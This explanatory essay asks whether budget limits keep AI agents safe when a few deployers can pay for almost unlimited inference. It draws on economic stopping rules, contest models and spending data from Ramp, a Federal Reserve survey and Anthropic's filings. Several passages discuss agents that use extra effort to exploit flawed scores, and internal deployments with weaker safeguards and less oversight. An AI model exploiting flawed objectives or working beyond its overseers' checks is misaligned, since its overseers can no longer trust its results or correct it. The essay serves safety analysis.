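# Do cost limits make AI agents safe when a few users can pay for almost unlimited effort?

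## The argument from cost and the objection to it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as web search or a command line, with little or no human input between steps. Every step costs money, and the deployer (the person, firm, laboratory or government that runs the agent and pays for it) can decide when to stop spending. Some writers on AI safety find this reassuring, because the classic accounts of AI catastrophe feature a machine that pursues its goal without limit, which an agent on a budget cannot do. The objection is that budgets differ enormously. A limit that constrains an ordinary customer may not constrain an AI laboratory using its own model, a government, or a rich firm with a very valuable problem to solve, and these deployers may pose most of the danger.

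Both positions are reconstructions. Their parts come from several authors, none of whom sets out the whole.

### How an agent runs and how a budget stops it

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of a word, and providers charge by the token. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. In a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared the model to an employee, with training as the employee's schooling and inference as time on the job. A model that answers at once is like an employee who must write a client's report in ten minutes with no second draft. Given a hundred minutes, or a thousand, the same employee can write a better report by criticising and revising drafts. "Effort" here means the inference compute used on one task,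 whether in one long run or in many parallel ones.

An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes for the company's own agent software. The model reads the instruction and either writes an answer or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. In one example, an agent instructed to fix failing tests runs the tests in the first round, reads two files in the second, and edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third. It then reports success. A cap of two rounds would have stopped it before the edit.

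A budget limit is a cap of this kind, imposed from outside the model on tokens, money, steps or time. In *Budgets*, a tutorial for Anthropic's platform, Avilla (2026) asked an agent for a brief on a software market, told it to keep researching until it was confident the brief was complete, and capped its spending at ten cents. The agent made eleven tool calls and stopped at twelve cents without writing the brief. (The platform checks the total only between requests to the model, so the last request can exceed the cap.) Avilla then raised the cap to five dollars, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83.

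Whoever sets such a cap can also raise or remove it, and in Anthropic's agent software the limits on rounds and dollars are both off by default. Avilla's agent stopped once at twelve cents because it hit the cap, and once at $1.83, with more than three dollars left, because the model had returned its final answer.

### Maximisers, satisficers and proxies

A maximiser is an agent that seeks the best achievable outcome. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why a maximiser may never finish even when its goal looks modest. In its example, a broomstick has to fill a cauldron by one o'clock. Its utility, the score it tries to maximise, is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise, so no outcome scores higher than a full cauldron. But the broomstick maximises expected utility, which here is just the probability that the cauldron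 is full. That probability never reaches exactly 1, because a camera may be faulty or a memory wrong. Another bucket might raise it from 0.999 to 0.9999. Some more laborious plan always ranks higher, so the broomstick keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

A satisficer stops at an outcome that is good enough. The satisficing diner books the first restaurant with four stars. For the broomstick, the rule would be to find any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, carry it out and do no more. This rule removes the pressure towards excess but does not forbid it. Arbital cautions that flooding the workshop would also meet the 0.95 threshold.

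A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for what people want. For example, a diner who wants a good dinner sorts restaurants by stars. Developers likewise select and train AI agents on scores, such as the share of software tests that pass or the ratings from human reviewers.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to become a poor measure of the real goal when someone optimizes hard for it. The restaurant with the most stars out of ten is probably good, but the top one out of ten thousand may well have bought its reviews, because a long enough search finds whatever scores highest, and cheating raises scores. Optimization pressure is how strongly a search selects for a high score. Arbital's *Mild optimization* applies this idea to safety measures with a subtle flaw. An agent that searches strange, extreme options to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score is likely to find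 the flaw, and one that stops at a good enough result is less likely to.

### The argument from cost

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe often assume an agent like the broomstick, which takes another step whenever the step helps at all. But someone has to pay for each step, and a sensible deployer stops paying when the next step is worth less than its price. Suppose a full cauldron is worth $50 to its owner and another round of checking costs $1. If that round raises the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999, it is worth 0.009 × $50, or 45 cents, so the owner switches the broomstick off before it floods the floor. The broomstick may have been trained as a maximiser, but it behaves like a satisficer in use. If the same holds for deployed agents in general, the goals that training leaves in a model matter less than people feared, because customers will pay only for bounded work.

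A version of this argument appeared in December 2014 in a comment on Grace's *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The commenter argued that limits on matter, energy and time rule out maximisation, and that nobody would pay the electricity bill of a machine that never stopped optimising. K. Eric Drexler later developed a related idea at length. In a conference talk, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described AI systems as performing services in bounded time with bounded resources. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that open-ended general agents offer no compelling value over a broad collection of such services. His argument is more about what people will want to build than about what it costs to run, and the report includes a chapter on the risks that AI services bring.

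The version of the argument based on price emerged with the "reasoning" models of late 2024, which improve their answers by using more inference compute. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, called expensive inference "a much more reassuring picture" for anyone worried about rogue AI. He suggested that when a superhuman system first appeared, the world would not have enough compute to run as many copies as a rebellion would need. Ord agreed about the early stages but did not expect the price to stay high. Wiblin's rough figure was a tenfold fall each year, which would bring a system that costs $10,000 an hour today down to $10 an hour in three years. Ord replied that the price must stop falling at some level, but that nobody knows what that level is.

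The forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* had reached a similar view in January 2025. OpenAI's o3 model, at its highest setting, then cost about $3,000 for a single puzzle from a test of visual reasoning. At that price, a scenario by the writer Holden Karnofsky looked much less plausible. In his scenario, whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. A terrorist group that stole such a model would also struggle to pay to run it, and fewer actors could use a model at its maximum output. The post concluded that inference scaling was "weakly positive" for AI safety. A later edit withdrew one of the supporting reasons, a hope that the extra reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) behind these models would be of a safer kind.

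The weakest step in the argument from cost is the inference that an agent that stops when the money runs out is behaving like a satisficer. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* proposes a standard of rationality for agents with limited resources, which is roughly that the agent's program should be the best solution to the constrained problem posed by its hardware and surroundings. Such an agent respects every limit but still maximises within them. Given ten times the money, a satisficer would return most of it, while a bounded maximiser would spend it all on a higher score. Avilla's agent left $3.17 of its five dollars unspent, which looks like satisficing, though one run on one market brief is thin evidence. The size of the budget hardly matters if agents reliably stop of their own accord, but if only the cap stops them, a great deal depends on who sets it.

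### The objection

If the only change to the cauldron example is that a full cauldron is worth $50 million, the extra check is worth $450,000 and still costs a dollar. The broomstick therefore keeps running under the same rule that made it switch off before.

Rank all deployers by what they spend. The median deployer is the one in the middle, and the highest-spending deployers, or the tail, are the small group at the top. The objection then has four premises:

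1. Spending on AI is very uneven, so the highest-spending deployers spend vastly more than the median deployer.
2. Some deployers will pay for near-maximal effort on tasks they value highly.
3. More effort makes an agent more dangerous.
4. The total risk depends more on the few largest efforts than on the typical one.

The conclusion is that the median deployer's budget is a poor basis for claims about safety.

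Premise 1 draws mostly on Ord's work. His essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought in February 2025, examines what follows when developers improve AI by spending more on each use of it. Until then, he observed, everyone could get the same quality of assistance for about a dollar a day. Once extra inference buys better answers, richer users can buy better answers, and OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord treated the era of equal service as over. His argument concerns what users can buy, and the section "How unevenly spending on AI is spread" covers the data on whether actual spending is as uneven as the premise requires.

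Premise 2 comes from more sources. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, its researcher Noam Brown wrote that later versions should think for hours, days or even weeks, and asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis; *Beware of the new scaling paradigm* reproduces the remark. In his essay for Forethought, Ord wrote that a user might spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem, and that someone with a handful of important tasks might spend 100,000 times as much. He told 80,000 Hours that he was most concerned about use outside the open market, by an AI company that decides to spend "a million times" the usual inference on its own important work, or by the government of the country where the company is based.

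*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the fullest account of why a company might do so. The paper defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company, so the company gains most by using its best systems to automate it. They argue that systems doing this work would probably have access to large amounts of compute. They also expect weaker safeguards on internal systems, because safeguards often reduce capability and there are no outside customers to complain. They acknowledge that there is little public evidence on any of this.

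In a reply under the January 2025 post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern reached the same conclusion with a shorter argument. Gwern argued that much of the purpose of a model like o1 is to generate training data for its successor. If serving customers now costs a thousand times more, Gwern added, the laboratory has a reason to keep the model in-house and spend the compute there. The high price that reassured the post's author therefore gives the laboratory a motive to become the heaviest user of its own model.

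Ord noted that many techniques for using more inference reach a plateau, so someone who buys 100,000 times as much compute may waste most of it. He added that the plateaus were moving to higher levels of compute, as o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. "How much a deployer will pay for one task" and "Laboratories, governments and large firms at full effort" test premise 2 against prices and recorded cases.

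Premise 3 rests on the broomstick example and Goodhart's law, and nothing in the economics establishes it. The employee comparison supports the opposite view, since people who have time to check their work usually make fewer mistakes. An agent could use its extra effort to exploit a flawed score or to catch its own errors. Which of these happens is an empirical question, discussed in "Whether more effort makes an agent more dangerous".

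The objection and the January 2025 post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* disagree about premise 4. The post argues that having fewer parties at maximum output is safer because of the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many parties can each take a harmful step alone, the most reckless of them decides for everybody. The objection is based on how much effort each remaining party can use. Counting parties seems right for a danger like terrorism, where one party's bad intention is enough, but wrong for loss of control, where a very large effort may do harm whatever its owner intended. "How much of the total risk lies with the highest spenders" gives figures for both approaches. Premise 4 could also fail if the biggest spenders watch their agents more closely than anyone else does. Stix and colleagues suspect that internal use is watched less closely, and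 "Whether the highest spenders are better supervised" examines the evidence.

If the premises hold, the problem for safety claims is partly statistical. A thousandfold increase in the world's largest budget would leave the median unchanged, so a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use) based on the typical budget would not change either. The increase might not show up elsewhere, since, as Ord told 80,000 Hours, a single internal use at a million times the normal effort consumes only as much compute as a million ordinary users. A cap can still make the particular run it governs safer, and the section "What a safety argument can take from a budget limit" discusses how far a safety argument can rely on that.

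## How much a deployer will pay for one task

Premise 2 holds that some deployers will pay for near-maximal effort on tasks they value highly. Since nobody can buy infinite effort, the premise depends on how fast the amount a deployer chooses to spend, c, grows with the value of success, V. If a thousandfold rise in V brings a thousandfold rise in c, only the value of the most valuable task limits effort, which is as close to "unbounded" as effort can come. If c only doubles when V rises a thousandfold, a deployer with an enormously valuable task stops at a sum that an ordinary customer could also afford, and premise 2 fails.

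A deployer with a large bill may have paid for one long run, many parallel attempts at the same task, or many separate tasks. A company whose agents answer a million support tickets at ten cents each spends $100,000, but little effort goes into any one ticket. Spending on many separate tasks bears on premise 1, while premise 2 concerns long runs and parallel attempts.

The same budget can solve more or fewer tasks depending on whether it is spent on one long run or several shorter ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the ten short runs raised the share solved from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard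 mathematics problems, they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with the short runs. The FrontierMath result is based on twelve problems, but on all five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in the comparison, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the budget. The best use of a large budget seems to be shifting towards a single long run.

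### The stopping rule

Write p(c) for the chance of success after spending c. The deployer's expected gain is

V·p(c) − c

and it is largest where V·p′(c) = 1, with p′(c) standing for the extra chance of success that one more dollar buys. This is the cauldron owner's rule in general form: spending stops when another dollar buys less than a dollar of expected value. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) traces a version of it to the economist Martin Weitzman's "Pandora's box" problem, in which someone pays to open boxes one at a time and keeps the best reward found, less the total cost. The paper treats each answer sampled from a language model as another box.

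How much the rule allows depends on the shape of p(c). Suppose first that failure falls exponentially:

p(c) = 1 − exp(−c/k)

Here, spending k dollars cuts the chance of failure to about 37%. If k is $1, every further 69 cents halves the chance of failure, however small it already is. The rule then gives c* = k·ln(V/k), where c* is the best amount to spend and V is the value of the task. The logarithm grows very slowly, so when k is $1, the best amount is about $6 for a task worth $500 and about $18 for a task worth $100 million.

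Now suppose that failure falls as a power law, for spending above k:

p(c) = 1 − (c/k)^(−a)

With a = 0.5, the deployer must spend four times as much to halve the chance of failure. The rule gives c* = (a·V·k^a)^(1/(1+a)), or about $40 for the first task and about $136,000 for the second.

| Value of success | Spending, exponential case | Chance of failure left | Spending, power-law case | Chance of failure left |
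|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $6 | 0.2% | $40 | 16% |
| $100 million | $18 | 1 in 100 million | $136,000 | 0.3% |

The second task is worth 200,000 times as much as the first. The deployer spends three times as much on it in the exponential case and about 3,400 times as much under the power law. A flatter power law, with a = 0.1, would raise spending on the $100 million task to about $2.3 million. In the exponential case, the deployer stops early because the chance of failure is already close to zero by $18.

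The $18 also depends on a k of $1, which suits only easy tasks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed one AISI test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in three of ten attempts. The blog post *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) priced each attempt at $12,500. If the attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, k is about $35,000, and under the exponential rule a deployer would spend up to about $279,000, or 22 attempts, for a $100 million prize. Raising the prize to $1 billion adds only $81,000, so spending still grows slowly. A deployer with $500 at stake would not start. The $12,500 price may well be too high. It works out at $125 per million tokens, whereas the runs in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which used other models and a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 each on average.

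Both cases assume that the deployer commits the whole budget in advance. A deployer who can check results along the way stops at the first success and only needs a rule for when to give up. Under the power law, after c dollars of failure, the chance that the next dollar brings success is about a/c, so it pays to continue until c reaches a·V. On the $100 million task, that limit is $50 million, but only about one such task in 7,000 reaches it, and the average bill is about $14,000. In the exponential case, the next dollar is always as likely to bring success as the first, so the deployer never has a reason to give up, and pays $1 on average. A typical bill can therefore be small even when the deployer is willing to spend far more.

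### Which shape the evidence favours

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated attempts by small models to solve 128 mathematics problems, and by users to make commercial models comply with 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on any single problem or request fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate across a whole set usually fell as a power law, a pattern that *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had already found for most of its tasks and models. The average falls slowly because a few problems have a tiny chance of success per attempt and remain unsolved long after the easy ones. For one model, no harmful requests were this difficult, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

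The curve a deployer faces depends on what the deployer knows about the task. Someone who has run many similar tasks knows roughly how hard the next one is and faces something like the exponential. Someone with a new problem faces the averaged curve, because the problem may be one of the nearly hopeless ones. An unproved theorem or an undiscovered drug is a new problem in this sense. The very valuable tasks in Brown's examples are all of this kind, which favours premise 2.

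Agents on long tasks show a third pattern. AISI, working with the security firm Irregular, found that on hacking tasks each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. The stopping rule then makes c a fixed share of V, which is unbounded effort in the sense defined above. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so the rule allows spending of about 8% of V. This trend cannot continue past a success rate of 100%. If 50 million tokens cost about $10, the trend would reach that limit at roughly $80,000, so a deployer with a $100 million task would keep spending until more tokens stopped raising the success rate.

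Long tasks also seem to have a minimum cost. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model completed the simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Below the minimum, p(c) is close to zero, so a deployer gets almost nothing for the money.

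On other tasks, performance levels off early. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and scores rose by 0.3 points. Nearly doubling an already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, also raised scores by 0.3 percentage points. On FrontierMath, by contrast, a tenfold increase added almost 12 percentage points, and on the hacking tasks all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. When the models had no feedback on their answers, at least 92% of runs on four of the five main benchmarks ended with tokens left because the model kept submitting the same answer. A richer owner could not have got more from those runs with the same software, but might have with a better setup.

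In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then stopped rising, and in the expensive runs the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. This is weaker evidence against large budgets than it looks, because the agents decided how long to work, and the expensive runs may have been the ones that had already gone wrong.

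The plateau comes soonest where nobody can check the answer. A deployer who samples a model a thousand times still has to choose one answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that choosing the most common answer stops helping after a few dozen samples. On questions where the most common answer is wrong, further samples only make it more certain that the wrong answer will be chosen. At that point p(c) is flat, and a deployer with $100 million at stake has no more reason to continue than one with $500. This limit does not apply to proofs that a computer can verify or to code that must pass tests. Ord likewise expects extra inference to help most where a solution is objectively verifiable. The evidence therefore supports premise 2 for tasks with a reliable check, such as hacking, mathematics and some programming, but gives it little support elsewhere.

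Agents do not apply the stopping rule well on their own. Bai and colleagues found that models generally spent more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved. *BAGEN* (2026) tested ending a run as soon as the model predicts that it cannot finish within its budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A 1.6-point drop costs the deployer 32 cents on a $20 task and $1.6 million on a $100 million task, so a deployer with the more valuable task has good reason to switch off early stopping.

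### Rivalry

In the cases so far, success depends only on what the deployer spends. When two firms race for a patent, or an attacker and a defender search the same software for flaws, it also depends on what the other side spends. Economists often model such rivalries as a Tullock contest, in which a player's chance of winning equals that player's share of total spending. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) writes this chance as x/(x + y), where x is one side's spending and y the other's. Economists first used the model to study rent-seeking, the effort people put into capturing a prize, and the paper describes it as well suited to market competition and cybersecurity.

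A deployer who spends x against a rival's y expects to gain V·x/(x + y) − x, which is largest where V·y/(x + y)² = 1. If the two rivals are equal, each spends V/4. For a $100 million prize that is $25 million each, about 180 times the power-law figure of $136,000. A deployer who cut back to $136,000 alone would win about once in 185 contests. Spending in this model is proportional to the value of the prize, so rivalry can produce unbounded effort even where a lone deployer would have stopped early.

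How much the richer side spends depends on how much the poorer side can afford. If a rival can afford only y, the best response is to spend √(V·y) − y, where V is the value of the prize. Against a rival with $10,000, a deployer who wants the $100 million prize spends $990,000, and spending more would be wasteful. Deployers spend very large sums when two rich ones compete.

Other contest models give different totals. In *Search Contests* (2026), rivals pay for each new draw and the best result wins. If they can draw as often as they like, their combined spending equals the prize. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) models contests as a series of battles. An early win, even a lucky one, makes the contest lopsided and reduces the incentive to spend, so the rivals' combined spending always stays below the prize. The Tullock figure, in which two equal rivals together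 spend half the prize, lies between these results.

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* applies the same reasoning to software security, arguing that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them, and that the market value of a successful attack determines how many tokens that takes. Cheaper tokens would then lead both sides to use more of them. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attacker and defender using a Tullock contest. In this model, the more the defender invests in AI, the more the attacker gains from each additional unit of its own AI investment, so investing in defence can lead the attacker to invest more.

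This assumes that more spending always brings some advantage. If both rivals have reached a plateau like the one on HealthBench, spending more gains them nothing and the escalation ends. The $25 million also includes everything a rival spends to win. In a real race, much of that would go to salaries and training, and only part to running an agent.

### Scarce compute, deadlines and willingness to pay

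The stopping rule counts a dollar of compute as costing a dollar. *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an article in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argues that this is wrong for a company that owns its chips. The company has already paid for them and will keep them running, so the cost of a task is the other work the chips could have done. Microsoft, for example, missed investors' growth expectations for Azure, its cloud business, because it gave chips to its own products and researchers first. Its finance chief said Azure would have grown by over 40 percent if all the new chips had gone there.

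If compute is so scarce that a dollar's worth would earn $3 in its next best use, the deployer should stop when another dollar buys less than $3 of expected value. In the power-law case, this cuts spending on the $100 million task from $136,000 to about $65,000, so scarcity lowers effort but does not come close to ending it. Scarcity can also push compute towards the deployers that premise 2 is about. Microsoft, for example, served its own needs before those of its cloud customers. Stratechery suggests that a shortage of compute was one reason Anthropic limited Mythos to a few companies able and willing to pay a great deal. The section "Laboratories, governments and large firms at full effort" covers what such organisations have spent.

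Deadlines also limit effort, because money cannot make a single run much faster. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 8.6 million tokens in a day. A deployer who needs an answer tomorrow can only add more agents in parallel, which is a poor substitute for a longer run on tasks with many dependent steps. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten parallel runs overtook one long run only when the total budget reached 9 to 10 million tokens. A short deadline may therefore stop a firm under attack from buying much useful effort on a hard problem. Time is much less of a limit for a laboratory that can leave an agent working on a research question for months.

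Ord, whose work supplies much of the case for premise 2, doubts that willingness to pay rises in step with the cost of inference. If the next large improvement required 1,000 times as much inference, use that now costs many consumers about $1 a day would cost $1,000 a day. He thinks most people will pay at most about $10 a day in the near future, or perhaps $30 if AI comes to cost as much as owning a car. Once spending reaches that limit, he expects the inference used per consumer query to grow only as fast as efficiency improves. He finds hundredfold or thousandfold increases more plausible in industrial uses such as coding, though he is sceptical there too. One reply is that extra inference lets agents complete longer tasks, which are worth more, so V rises along with c.

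The stopping rule supports Ord on ordinary use, since a consumer's question is worth the same however much the answer costs to produce. It is also consistent with his expectation of enormous spending on a few important tasks, because those tasks have a very high V. But limited spending on ordinary use could still affect the highest spenders, because in Ord's account, growth in the number of users and in how much they use AI has paid for past growth in compute. If ordinary customers will not pay for much more inference, companies may build fewer chips, which would make compute scarcer for everyone, including deployers who would pay almost anything for it.

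## How unevenly spending on AI is spread

Ord argues for premise 1, that a few deployers spend vastly more than the median deployer, based on what users can buy. Evidence on their actual purchases comes from a payments company with tens of thousands of American business customers, a survey of executives, and the accounts of Anthropic, which sells the models.

### What American firms pay

Ramp (2026), a company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, publishes a monthly index of what its customers spend on AI. The index draws on card payments, invoices and bank transfers from more than 85,000 American firms. Ramp identifies AI payments by the seller's name and the items listed on receipts and bills, then divides each firm's monthly total by its number of employees. According to TechInformed (2026), the total includes subscriptions to language models and coding agents, tokens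 bought from a provider for a firm's own software, and rented computing infrastructure.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), the index's November update, gives the monthly figures below for October. The other columns are calculated from those figures.

| Firms that pay for AI | Per employee per month | Per employee per day | Multiple of the median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $16.32 | $0.54 | 1 |
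| Top 10%, median within the group | $801 | $26 | 49 |
| Top 1%, median within the group | $10,200 | $335 | 625 |

Ord doubted that most people would soon pay more than about $10 a day for AI. The median firm pays about a twentieth of that per employee, and the median firm in the top 1% pays more than thirty times as much.

The table leaves out firms that pay nothing for AI, which made up 43% of Ramp's customers in October. Including them would lower the median below $16.32, to the amount spent by a firm about an eighth of the way up a list of paying firms ranked from lowest to highest spending. Some of the firms that pay nothing still use AI through employees' free tools or personal accounts, which Ramp cannot see.

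The sharp rise in the top-1% figure from the $7,449 that Ramp published in June, in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), is not a reliable measure of growth because the two figures are not comparable. In October, Ramp added new AI vendors to its estimates and revised the top-1% series upward for every period. Its estimate for July started at about $7,400, rose to $7,976 as late transactions arrived, and was $9,873 after the October revision. A few large bills can also move the figure, since the top 1% of paying firms contains only about 500 firms. The ratio between the top 1% and the median firm has been steadier, at about 650 in the June figures and 625 in the latest ones.

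Ramp describes its customers as larger than most American firms, and as faster-growing and readier to adopt new technology than the average one, although software start-ups make up less than 10% of them. Ramp's median is therefore probably above the national one. But Ramp could undercount spending at the top, because large companies can buy models through their cloud providers, and Ramp may not recognise the cost as AI spending if it is part of a general cloud bill.

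Ramp also stands to gain when companies worry about their AI bills, because it sells software for managing token spending. It declines to sell the data behind its research, but it publishes the research partly to become better known.

A survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which has no such interest, found a similar imbalance. For *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked senior executives in March 2026 what their firms would spend on AI that year. More than half expected to spend at most $200 per employee, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. Ramp's median firm spends $16.32 a month, or $196 a year. The close match is partly luck, because the survey question also covered hardware, training and IT support, and Ramp's figure excludes firms that pay nothing.

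Industry explains only part of the gap. Barrero and colleagues found that firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee on average, against nearly $900 in manufacturing. That is a fourfold difference, while the difference between the top tenth of firms and the median firm is at least fourteenfold.

### The median deployer and the median dollar

Kharazian also reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Ramp has data only on its own customers' payments, so the figure is best read as a share of spending by firms on its platform, and it excludes what consumers pay the two companies. The 1% are mostly venture-funded technology, finance and technical-services companies.

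If one firm spends $80 on AI and 99 others split $20 equally, the median firm spends about 20 cents. A dollar picked at random from the $100 total has an 80% chance of coming from the firm that spends $80. If the dollars are ranked by the size of the bill they belong to, the median dollar also comes from that firm.

"Typical use of AI" can therefore mean what the median deployer does or what the median dollar pays for, and on Ramp's figures these are very different. A random sample of 50 firms would have about a 60% chance of including none of the top 1%, which account for four-fifths of the spending. A safety claim based on such a sample could be accurate for almost every firm but still be wrong about most of the spending. Whether it would also be wrong about most of the risk depends on how risk grows with spending, which is discussed in "How much of the total risk lies with the highest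 spenders".

The Atlanta survey gives some independent support for heavy concentration, though not for a figure as high as 80%. Weighted by firms' number of employees, planned spending averaged $2,068 per employee, at least ten times what the median firm expected to spend. Barrero and colleagues calculated this average after replacing every value above the 99th percentile with the value at that percentile. Without this adjustment, the average is $3,108, so about a third of it comes from the top 1%'s spending above the 99th-percentile value. The top 1%'s full share must be somewhat larger.

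### Anthropic's customers

Premise 1 concerns a deployer's total spending, so spending per employee is an imperfect measure for it. A start-up with two employees and a monthly bill of $20,400 spends as much per employee as the median firm in Ramp's top 1%. A company with 100,000 employees that spends $100 a month on each falls far below that group, but its monthly bill is $10 million. Anthropic's accounts instead rank customers by their total bills.

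Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that in the twelve months to the end of September, more than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each, more than 1,900 at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. According to Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment-research profile that draws on the amended filing, the 11,900 contributed $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers contributed the rest.

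On these figures, 0.03% of customers provide almost three-quarters of the revenue. The smaller customers paid an average of about $230 over the year, close to the cost of a year of Anthropic's $20-a-month subscription. The larger ones paid an average of about $2.2 million, nearly 10,000 times as much. The gap is wider than Ramp's, mainly because the ranking includes individual subscribers as well as firms and does not adjust for a customer's size.

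Revenue is also spread unevenly among the large customers. About six times as many customers spend over $100,000 as spend over $1 million, and nearly eight times as many spend over $1 million as spend over $10 million. If the number of customers fell tenfold at each step, every bracket would bring in about the same revenue. It falls by less, so the higher brackets probably bring in more.

Anthropic's five largest customers, whom it does not name, provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as Muppidi and Hirsch reported in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (2026). Revenue for those months was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so the five paid an average of about $1.7 billion each. No customer provided more than 10% of revenue.

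The largest customers' share of Anthropic's revenue is falling. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that the two largest customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025. According to Sacra, customers outside the top five provided 79% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That leaves 21% for the top five, down from roughly 29% in the first half of the year. But total revenue grew so fast that the top five still paid about 50% more in the third quarter than in an average quarter of the first half. Premise 1 depends on the size of these customers' budgets rather than their share of revenue.

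Some very large customers may be software companies that build Claude, Anthropic's model, into their own products. A company with a million users would appear as one very large account, even if each user's request cost only a few cents. Cloud providers do not seem to distort the figures in the same way. The marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft carried 48% of Anthropic's sales, so at least one of them must have carried 16% or more. Since no customer exceeded 10% of revenue, Anthropic must be counting the buyers behind the marketplaces as its customers.

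### How heavy spenders limit themselves

In the spring of 2026, some technology companies treated high token use as the mark of a good employee, a fad called "tokenmaxxing". ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) reports that Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 was not using $250,000 of tokens. Ramp's top 1% now spend at an annual rate of $122,400 per employee, about half of Huang's $250,000, but Ramp's figure is an average over all staff, while Huang's was for engineers.

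Heavy use of AI became less fashionable once companies saw the bills. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting their employees' use of AI, and Amazon had scrapped a leaderboard that ranked staff by usage. AT&T reportedly restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Other companies made cheaper models the default for all staff.

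A Bain consultant quoted by ABC News explained the change with the example of a company that spends $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers. Its monthly bill is $4 million, a sum no manager had planned for. Among the large firms she advised, token costs had been doubling almost every other month.

These caps are good evidence that large firms control their total bills, but only weak evidence of what those firms would pay for a task they valued at $100 million. The caps apply to the everyday work of thousands of employees, where most tasks are worth little and the stopping rule implies a low limit anyway. A firm that caps each developer's monthly allowance can still give one project a thousand times as much.

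Ramp's data show that the drop in spending was brief. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Ramp reported that spending by the top 1% had fallen by almost 10% in August. It suggested summer holidays as a harmless explanation, along with price cuts and a move to cheaper models. In the revised figures, spending per employee fell from $9,873 in July to $8,568 in August, then rose to $9,568 in September and $10,200 in October, above the July peak.

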